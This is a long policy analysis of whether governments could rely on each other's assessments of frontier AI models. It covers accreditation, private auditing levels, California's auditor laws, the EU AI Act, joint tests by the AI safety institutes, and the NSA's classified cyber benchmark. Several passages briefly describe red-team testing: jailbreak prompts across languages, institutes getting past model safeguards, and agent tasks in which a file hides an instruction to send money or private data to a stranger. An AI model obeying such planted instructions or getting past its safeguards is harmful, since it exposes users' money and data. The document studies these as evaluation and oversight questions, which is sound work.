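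These terms would suit AI testing with few changes, except for the article on confidentiality, which mentions trade secrets, commercial information and continuing investigations but not classified material. But the annex on electrical safety failed despite good terms. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) approves the laboratories that test electrical equipment for workplaces. Under the annex, OSHA was to rely on European authorities to examine European laboratories on site (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2003).

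According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003* (2003), the United States did not follow the agreed procedures for recognising European laboratories and failed to maintain the legal powers OSHA needed to rely on European visits. The Council suspended the whole annex on the European side. This is one party's account, but later events suggest that OSHA had a real objection to handing over the check. The European Commission asked OSHA to accept a manufacturer's own declaration that a product was safe. OSHA invited comments on the idea in 2008 and rejected it in December 2010. Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system* quotes the agency's head defending the existing system as reliable and cost-effective.

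OSHA and its European counterparts disagreed about who had to visit a laboratory, and later about whether a laboratory had to test the product at all, although neither side was protecting state secrets. Progress was also slow on medical devices, where FDA, NIST and CEC were still preparing joint reports on implementation more than four years after the signing.

The annex on medicines recovered, and it is the more useful case for AI because it concerns inspections by state officials. It was meant to let American and European authorities rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. The American medicines regulator, FDA, and its European counterpart, EMA (2026), both state that the 1998 version was never fully implemented. The European Union and United States' *United States — European Union amended sectoral annex for pharmaceutical good manufacturing practices* (2017) made recognition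 depend on an assessment of each foreign authority. American officials started by watching European auditors examine a member state's inspectorate, including its inspectors at work in a factory. The American officials used 78 indicators and did not require procedures identical to their own.

This version took effect in November 2017. According to FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency has since found the human-medicines authorities of all 27 EU countries and 18 of the veterinary authorities capable. The annex still excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs. Governments can therefore rely on the findings of foreign civil servants after observing their work. But the United States and the EU took nineteen years from the first signature to reach that point, even though the field had established inspection rules and little that a security agency would want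 to hide.

### A state institute in the same chain

ISO/IEC 17025 does not exclude state bodies, and government food and forensic laboratories are accredited in many countries. UKAS could probably accredit UK AISI to run a fixed set of cyber tasks with fixed settings and to report the score with its uncertainty. Even this limited accreditation would be useful, because a foreign government would know that the score was sound.

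Accrediting an AI institute would not tell a foreign government what it most wants to know, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. A laboratory that tests routers can check its method on a transmitter of known strength, but an AI institute has no reference model whose dangerous abilities it knows in advance. A developer could train a model with a hidden ability and see whether the institute finds it. Until such trials are routine, an accreditor could confirm that a low score is accurate but not that it reflects a weak model. This problem would exist even if every test task were public. Classified tasks would add another, because the accreditor would need assessors who have security clearances and also understand elicitation.

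Foreign peers could watch an institute test a model with unclassified tasks, much as American officials watched European drug inspectors. If the tasks were classified, nationality would largely decide who could attend. UK AISI might be able to admit Canadians but not the EU AI Office, and if the tasks came from an American agency, it would need American consent to admit even the Canadians. Other countries could then rely on the few observers who had attended, as they do with the smartcard catalogue. This reliance would work less well here, because the observers would probably all belong to the same intelligence partnership, and outsiders might expect them to be lenient with each other.

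Unpublished methods need not prevent recognition. An accredited laboratory can use its own private method as long as the accreditor has examined it. UK AISI publishes some of its methods, including Inspect, the software it uses for many of its evaluations. The American centre runs some of its tests on classified tasks. A recognising state could accept such testing if someone it trusted had examined the methods, and it would want to know who had done so.

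The institutes' dependence on their governments is harder to deal with. A private laboratory that loses a client over an unwelcome result has others, but a state institute depends on a single government, which pays for it and may care about the result. The American government may want American models to sell abroad, and the British government needs developers to keep granting its institute access. European drug inspectors are civil servants too, but what they inspect is set by law, and UK AISI's tests have no comparable statutory basis. A recognising state could ask either government for a written rule on who may delay, alter or suppress a finding, which the government could provide without revealing any secrets.

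Other countries do not automatically reject an assessor that belongs to a security agency, as the Spanish and American certification bodies in the Common Criteria arrangement show. But a firewall's certificate is of little use to an intelligence agency, while a model that finds software flaws could be valuable to it. The agency might prefer to use an attack that the model discovered rather than report it. A foreign government cannot tell from a short verdict whether the agency has withheld a finding, and an agency that had withheld nothing would have trouble proving it.

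### Why governments test models themselves

State testers also have advantages that a private laboratory would struggle to match. Staff with clearances can learn which step in making a weapon holds attackers back, and so which of a model's answers would matter. They can also learn from intelligence reports what real groups are attempting. A tester without this information has to work from published sources, and may spend weeks on a danger that specialists consider minor. Developers also do not pay a state institute for its verdict, so the institute does not depend on them for future contracts.

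Another common and important argument for state testing is that governments can get access to models without safeguards. This argument favours them less clearly than the other two. A developer may trust a state body more to keep the model secure, but some developers already let private testers switch the filters off.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for a large private profession of AI auditors. But they think the most demanding audits probably need government involvement for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. Such audits might need people from more than one country who hold security clearances.

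### Private auditors and the four assurance levels

The paper defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI models. They have useful experience, but some of their employers would benefit if such audits became common.

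They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each adds to the access that the level below provides.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an outside interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; hidden models; any deliberate concealment |
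| AAL-2 | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and past incidents; safety documents; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; training data; any decision or process; internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
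| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware and sites at short notice, through several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 auditor can report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model gives reliable help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor can add that she repeated some of the company's tests and got the same results. At AAL-3, she could say that the company had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Only AAL-4 is meant to convince a reader who assumes that the company, or a state behind it, is actively cheating. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on basic AI safety.

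In January 2026, no existing audit went beyond AAL-1. The paper expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting company secrets and standardising methods. It said the top two levels might follow in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Its admittedly loose cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

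Like the assurance levels of the Common Criteria, the AALs measure how thorough an assessment was, so a company could do badly in an AAL-3 audit. A Common Criteria certificate covers one product, but from AAL-2 upwards the auditor also examines the company's wider practices. The paper justifies this by what it calls abstraction errors. An auditor may correctly find that a company's main model is well controlled while a riskier version runs inside the company or at a favoured customer. The company may also change a filter or add a tool the week after the test. A foreign government that accepts a verdict on one model needs to know whether its citizens are using that model in that configuration, which auditors check at AAL-2 but not at AAL-1.

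Such a scale would let a government considering a foreign assessment learn how much the auditor had seen without seeing the material itself. A regulator could rely only on reports at AAL-2 or above. Private auditors who use only open sources and company information also avoid classified material, so they would need only the company's consent to send a report abroad. However, they would know less than a state institute about the gravest weapons risks. It might therefore make sense to rely on private auditors for a company's conduct and on state institutes for the classified tests, but the recognising state would then have to trust two assessors.

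A European government would also need a reason to trust a private auditor. The paper recommends an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to oversee them, modelled on the American board that supervises financial auditors. At AAL-3, an oversight body would receive the full reports and could inspect the audit. If that body were purely American, the European government would need a reason to trust it instead.

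Consumer groups objected to private foreign assessors long before frontier AI. In its 2001 paper, TACD called the medical-devices annex of the 1998 agreement unacceptable because it shifted regulatory duties to private bodies in another country. It warned that looser oversight would give industry more opportunities to evade the rules. The same concern applies to frontier AI, since a European regulator might rely on an American firm that an American developer had chosen and paid. The auditing proposal calls for auditors to disclose financial ties and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing firms and the companies they audit. At AAL-3, it would also require audit funding to come from someone other than the company under audit.

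### Outside auditors in the laws and commitments of 2026

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which makes audits compulsory. The laws are meant to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Assembly Bill 1405, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes, sets minimum rules for AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with Californian AI law must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the conditions. Auditors may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the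 company within the past year. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit, and they must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. Registration shows that an auditor has accepted these rules and filed its papers, but does not establish that it is competent.

Senate Bill 813 creates that finding and lets the same agency designate auditors as independent verification organisations if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish its criteria and set procedures for suspending a designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. The company under assessment may pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law gave the agency until 2028 to complete this work, but an executive order later in September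 moved the deadline to May 2027. The order also called for advice on placing these auditors inside frontier developers' laboratories.

Senate Bill 813 could support recognition abroad better than the registration law, because the Californian agency would do much of what a designating authority did under the 1998 agreement. The law also has a sensible rule on secrecy. An auditor may redact its yearly report on its standards and methods to protect trade secrets or American national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the secret allows, so a foreign reader would at least know where the gaps were. It must also keep the full version for five years.

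The agency may also reuse audits that companies commissioned to meet similar requirements elsewhere, and the text does not restrict this to American requirements. California might therefore rely on foreign assessments before any foreign country relies on California's. Mondaq cautions that such reuse would not be automatic.

The scope of the audits is a bigger problem for a foreign government. Auditors would check compliance with state law, and under Senate Bill 53 a developer defines its own capability thresholds. Brussels could learn from a clean report that a company had followed its own rules, but not whether those rules were adequate. California also states that it endorses no AI model, and in a lawsuit over harm a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A foreign regulator has little reason to treat an audit as conclusive if a Californian court would not.

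Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also provides for outside auditors. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so only the federal government could sign an agreement like that of 1998, and it would have to adopt the states' auditors as its own. The politics of 2026 did not favour this. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes California's governor sharply criticising President Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal rules.

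At the federal level, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies' commitments cover internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord has no legal force, and Trump described it as a way for the industry to "self-police". However, it covers several leading American developers at once, which neither state law can guarantee. If the signatories agreed to use accredited auditors at a stated level, such as AAL-2, other governments would have comparable reports on all of them. Companies can promise to have an external auditor without settling how much the auditor may see or who decides whether it is competent.

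### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the EU AI Act already allows an assessment body in a country outside the Union to do the work of a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU rules. The Union must first have an agreement with that country, and the body must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements.

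Notified bodies under the Act assess high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for biometric identification, though providers may assess many of these themselves. General-purpose models fall under a separate chapter, in which providers test and document their models under the AI Office's supervision and no notified body issues a certificate. Article 39 therefore does not cover frontier models themselves. A foreign body could assess a biometric system that a company had built on one, but that assessment would not cover whether the underlying model helps people make weapons.

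A British assessment of a frontier model would have no legal effect in the EU, even if the EU signed an Article 39 agreement with Britain and UK AISI opened all its test tasks to European inspectors. The AI Office can give a foreign assessment weight as evidence, and the EU's code of practice has its own provisions on external evaluators, but neither amounts to mutual recognition.

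## Joint tests by government institutes and the subjects they left out

American officials came to rely on European drug inspectors by watching them work. The government institutes that test AI models have tried a less intrusive method since 2024, with members of their international network testing the same models together and comparing results. None of the three exercises they have published tested whether a model could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In late 2024, however, the American and British institutes tested two new models together, and biology was one of their subjects.

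### The network and its pilot of November 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November, the day its ten members launched the network. They described themselves as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and hoped for "a new phase of international cooperation" on the subject. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network took its present name, which refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry, confirmed the change and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The new name describes the joint exercises better, because members had used them from the start to study how to measure models and had drawn few conclusions about whether the models were safe.

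The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024, with input from other members. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run an identical copy. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the pilot focused on exploring questions of method "rather than on producing novel or safety-oriented results". The institutes used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and general questions in fourteen languages. The members accepted that the first two were probably too easy to distinguish between good models.

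The institutes got different scores on the mathematics problems, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American institute measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. Their staff exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs extracted the model's answers in different ways and allowed it different lengths of reasoning. Correcting these differences raised Singapore's score to 96.2%.

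The reading test produced a wider gap that nobody could correct in this way. The Americans scored the model at 82.7, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the British at 73.3, on a scale that combines how many of the right answers the model finds with how many of its answers are right. The Americans had spent more time on their instructions to the model and let it reason before answering. All three scores were correct measurements of the same model after different amounts of elicitation.

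The pilot may be the most useful thing the network has done for recognition. Three competent institutes got scores that differed by up to 6.5 points on school mathematics, and they had to share their evidence files to find out why. If the tasks had been classified and the institutes had not shared their logs, Singapore might have kept a score that was six points too low. In a test of weapons knowledge, an underestimate like that could make a dangerous model look safe.

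Only the Americans ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the Americans had given it worked examples in English throughout. Members discussing the results thought native speakers could make such tests fairer, and the idea was taken up in the next exercise.

### Ten languages and a French cyber benchmark

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The testers used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They measured whether the models' safeguards held in five areas: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the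 full results of the language tests.

The 699 English prompts came from public collections: 400 from an industry benchmark, 48 from a Japanese dataset, and 251 from a set of jailbreak attempts from Meta. The institutes translated them or checked machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the grades.

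Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili, a model sometimes warned the user but still gave part of the harmful instructions. An assessor who tests only in English would miss this, so a country whose citizens speak other languages has a reason to do some of its own testing even if it trusts the foreign institute completely.

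The method had weaknesses that would be obvious to an accreditor. The published figures rest on a single run in each language, although repeated trial runs in a few languages had given consistent results. Most languages had few human graders, and Vij and colleagues report that some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Literal translation left English names in non-English prompts, which made the test less realistic.

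A separate part of the exercise dealt with cyberattacks. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Britain ran Mistral Large on an internal benchmark developed by France and on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. The model attempted each Cybench challenge ten times in English and Korean. The summary's figure of more than 130,000 cyber prompts includes repeats, because the model received 13,000 French prompts ten times each.

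The network therefore did not avoid every sensitive subject. Cybench was already public, so the members disclosed nothing by using it. The French benchmark is more interesting because it was unpublished and France let another government run it. The network did not describe the prompts or call them classified, and they may have been fairly harmless. But France gave its test material to the British institute despite not belonging to the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence partnership. That is a small precedent for sharing part of an evidence file outside such a partnership.

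The American role in this exercise was small, and American staff seem to have advised on the cyber tests without running any. The network's summary lists the United States among the members that gave input and analysis on those tests, but Vij and colleagues do not include it among the nine participants in the language tests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not name the United States either. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries, perhaps because it counts the whole network.

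### Testing agents in July 2025

The network published its third exercise on 17 July 2025, when its members met in Vancouver. The exercise tested agents, models that use software tools to complete a task in several steps. The nine participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. None publicly explained why the United States did not take part.

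Singapore led tests on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information. In one kind of task, the user asked for something harmful, such as help finding a fake passport. In another, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third kind required ordinary care, for example when a user asked the agent to post messages and one contained a password.

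*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the source of each task, and its figures add up to 158 tasks in English. Translation into eight other languages brought the total to roughly 1,500. Kenya wrote ten of the 158, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the rest came from public benchmarks. The tools only simulated their effects, so no money moved when an agent agreed to transfer it.

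The two models tested as agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the closed model passed about 57% of tasks in its best language and the open-weight model about 35%. The best results had reached about 99% in the earlier language tests, which used simple conversations and different models. The pass rate does not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, if it could not work the tools.

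Automatic grading was also unreliable. Two other models served as judges, and their grades differed from the human graders' in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages the models' grades were more lenient. Institutes that grade thousands of transcripts will probably have to use such judges, so a recognising state should ask how many grades a person checked.

Britain led the cyber tests and ran them with Australia and the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the Office helped run them. Staff from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts. The testers ran two open models on two existing benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. The institutes agreed on common settings, then each varied some of them to see how much the results changed.

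When the testers doubled the text an agent could use on each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), it solved almost no additional tasks. Making the answers more random made one model less accurate and hardly affected the other. The most worrying finding was that the models had run into faults in the virtual machines on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores. The testers could discover this only because they had the transcripts. A foreign government that received only the scores would have blamed the models for every failure.

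The network's later work has focused on guidance. Its two long technical reports are dated 2026 but describe the 2025 exercises. In February 2026 the members announced that they agreed on principles for the reproducibility, transparency and objectives of evaluations, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). AISI's account of the July meeting in Seoul mentions plans for more guidance on agents, but no fourth joint test.

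American staff had a larger part in this work than in the tests of 2025. They helped shape the common method, though they had stayed out of the largest exercise that used one. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST wrote that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. NIST also promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

### What the American and British institutes tested together

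In the spring of 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety, under which their institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model (ITPro, *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*). By the autumn the institutes were testing models before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and safeguards. They published their report on 19 November, in the same week as the network's results on school mathematics.

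The two institutes ran separate tests, then worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. In biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. The model did about as well as rival models and, in most categories, well below human experts. With access to software tools, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute also had findings in biology, but the report states only that the institute "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time".

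The two institutes published more about cyberattack capabilities. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of the Cybench challenges in the American test, against 35% for the best comparison model. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. The model solved 36% of those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience, against 29% for the best comparison model. Both institutes also found ways around the safeguards they tested, and UK AISI used some private jailbreaks.

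In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. It covered biology, cyberattack and software, but not safeguards, because the version they tested did not yet have all of its protections. Given ten attempts at each Cybench challenge, o1 solved 45% of them and the best comparison model solved 35%. Experts from the National Security Agency and from CISA, the American cyber-defence agency, read the transcripts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. Security agencies could therefore contribute to a published test done with a foreign institute, at least when the tasks were public. The British findings on biology were again not published.

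UK AISI's private cyber tasks show how much an institute can disclose without publishing a test. For o1, the institute explained its difficulty scale, which runs from no skill to the skills of a well-resourced state, described a sample of tasks in a line each, and gave scores by level. A foreign reader could learn from this that almost all the tasks were at the lower levels and that none tested for state-level skills. The institute also admitted it had not had time to find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

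That amount of detail also exposed an inconsistency in o1's score on apprentice-level cyber tasks. The summary gives it as 46%, equal to the best comparison model, but the detailed results give 36% for o1 and 46% for the comparison model. There were only 13 of these tasks, so the discrepancy amounts to little more than one task and may be an editing error. Still, a government that had received only the summary would have believed the two models performed equally well.

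Neither report gives a verdict on the model, and both warn readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether it is "safe or appropriate for release". OpenAI's safety document for o1 mentions the tests but does not include their results.

The table compares what the network covered with what the two allies covered.

| Subject | Network exercises, 2024–2025 | US-UK tests, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
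| Biology | Absent | Both models; American results published, British withheld |
| Chemical and nuclear weapons | Absent | Not among the subjects |
| Cyberattack | Public benchmarks and one unpublished French set | Public tasks, and private British ones |
| Software and AI development | Absent | Both models |
| Safeguards | Ten languages, with public prompts | Claude only, with public jailbreaks and private British ones |
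| Fraud and leaks by agents | Nine languages, mostly with public tasks | Absent |
| Mathematics and reading | Public benchmarks | General reasoning, in British tests |

### Why the network stayed away from weapons

The institutes' explanation is that their methods were immature. They called the pilot a proof of concept, and in July 2025 they cited "the nascency of agentic testing" as the reason for studying methods before results. This is believable, given the trouble they had with school mathematics tests, but it does not fully explain the choice of subjects, because agent testing was also new and the network took it up for that reason.

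Members also differed greatly in experience. By May 2024, UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had tested public models for their abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) records that Australia drew on researchers from its national science agency, a university and several private organisations. In each exercise a few institutes ran most of the tests, while others translated, graded or read transcripts. Languages suited this division of labour because a smaller institute could contribute something that UK AISI could not. No member has publicly given unequal experience as a reason for the choice of subjects, but it would be awkward for a member to publish that about its partners.

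The institutes chose the models partly for convenience, because they could test an open-weight model without the developer's help. Testing an unreleased model would have required a company to give up to ten governments access to it. But convenience does not explain the choice of subjects, since the testers could have asked Mistral Large about biology as easily as about hacking.

The members' priorities probably mattered more. In most member countries, people use AI in languages other than English, which developers had tested less. Seah and colleagues chose fraud partly because criminals already use AI to write phishing messages. A government may reasonably give fraud priority over a biological attack that has not happened.

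Canadian guidance published by ISED would let evaluators share datasets on weapons only in limited contexts, with carefully vetted recipients who need to know. Those conditions would be hard to meet in an exercise with nine or ten governments. ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the United States set up its own interagency taskforce for tests on such subjects. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) also describes CAISI's evaluations of chemical, biological and cyber abilities as work that CAISI coordinates among American agencies. The unpublished British biology findings also suggest that secrecy limits sharing, though UK AISI never gave a reason for withholding them.

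But secrecy cannot explain why the network ran no biology tests. LAB-Bench was public, and the American institute had published results on it three months before the Paris meeting, so the network could have used it as it used Cybench. Some members may have felt that even harmless biology tests attract the wrong kind of interest. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "attention hazards" for the risk that publicity itself will point people towards a danger. The American institute evidently did not consider this a serious objection to publishing its scores.

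Immature methods and the members' own priorities seem enough to explain what the network chose to test. Secrecy would have become the main obstacle if the members had wanted to move from public biology questions to realistic tests of weapons knowledge. There is no public sign that they tried, so the exercises provide little evidence of how much ten governments could share about weapons if they agreed to run such tests.

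### What a recognising state gains from the exercises

The exercises have helped most with the lack of a known measurement method. In the pilot, the institutes discovered how their methods differed only after testing. For the Paris cyber tests, they agreed on prompts and settings beforehand and used UK AISI's Inspect software, which made the transcripts quicker to review. They also discussed registering their test plans in advance so that none could change its method after seeing the results. If two institutes follow such rules, a difference between their scores is more likely to reflect a difference between the models.

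The network could take this further at little risk. Laboratories in other fields often measure identical samples to find out how far their results diverge. Every few months, the institutes could do the same with an open-weight model and unclassified tasks, and publish each member's scores. A government would then know roughly how far a foreign institute's results might differ from those of its own. The exercise would not show that an institute is equally good at testing with classified tasks, but one that is careless with unclassified tasks is probably careless with classified ones too.

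Like the network's guidance, the exercises did not oblige members to accept each other's results. They also produced no verdict for members to accept, because the network attached the same kind of disclaimer to the Paris exercise as the Americans and British did to their reports.

For a government that wants to rely on CAISI's assessments, the largest gap in the joint tests is limited American participation. Most leading models come from American companies, so CAISI's methods are the ones other countries most need to compare with their own. The 2024 pilot is the network's only published exercise in which American staff ran tests themselves, and its hardest questions were about reading comprehension and general knowledge.

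## The American classified benchmark for cyber capability

In June 2026 the American government made its signals-intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), responsible for deciding which AI models have advanced cyberattack abilities. The NSA uses a classified test and a threshold that the government has not published. Because most leading models are American, other governments may want to rely on this cyber assessment more than any other. However, they cannot examine it, and nothing published so far requires anyone to tell them the results.

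### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links it to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An early draft would have required testing of new models, and a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model.

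Most of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) deals with defending computer systems, but Section 3 covers new AI models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the American cyber-defence agency) 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmarking process measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets a threshold for them. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term, which leaves the agencies to work out what it means.

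This designation is much narrower than a safety assessment. It covers cyberattack but not biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Section 3 also does not mention safeguards, so a designation describes what a model can do, not whether its risks are acceptable.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government helps to choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. This limited release may come well before the public one. Section 3 does not mention foreign governments, either as partners or as recipients of results.

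Government access is subject to terms on confidentiality, security, permitted use and nondisclosure. These terms protect the developer's model and trade secrets, and the government's test is classified, so an ally that wanted to see a result might need permission from both the developer and the government. The agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order does not define "appropriate".

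Under the last clause of section 3, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause does not restrict the government's powers under other laws, and the government used one of those powers ten days later. Five Democratic senators describe what happened in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an undisclosed security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after private negotiations.

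Think tanks on both sides of American politics concluded that the programme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto system of preapproval on 26 June, the day OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI publicly disclosed the government's request, but that doesn't show what it would have done without the example of Anthropic. A foreign government might welcome some pressure on developers to take part, because it learns nothing from a review about the models they keep out. But it cannot see what the American government asks for in return.

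### What is known of the August framework

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It did not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders know about the framework mainly from press reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent edits. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* relays a report that the companies asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and that the White House agreed.

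The framework reportedly applies only to proprietary models with leading cyber abilities, not to open ones. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds, also citing an unnamed source, that it covers only American developers' top products. If so, a capable open model could stay outside the review. Foreign governments can test open models for themselves most easily, so this gap matters less abroad than for the programme's own aims.

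In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the administration must release the results of a review or even confirm that one took place. The public learned that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it in an interview. He called the process "productive".

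The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted, among other unknowns, that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This already mattered in practice, because the administration had recently asked two developers to withhold models from Britain.

Two White House announcements since August do not explain how the NSA tests a model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the White House Accord of 29 September and a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, announced on 4 October. The force is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

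### How security agencies came to lead the testing

The NSA's deciding role is new. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of AI models between civilian and security agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the civilian Commerce Department, became developers' main contact for voluntary tests before and after release. The NSA was to build up classified testing of cyber abilities. The Department of Energy, through its nuclear weapons agency, was to build up classified and unclassified testing for nuclear and radiological risks.

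A month later the institute brought these agencies together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired. The taskforce's members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. Experts from NSA and CISA also commented on the tests of OpenAI's o1 that December.

In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI, which was to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks and assess foreign adversaries' AI systems. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in these years from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattack.

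Even the civilian institute had no duty to be open about its tests. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. Results from those settings are harder to share, because a finding that would reveal a classified task must also be classified.

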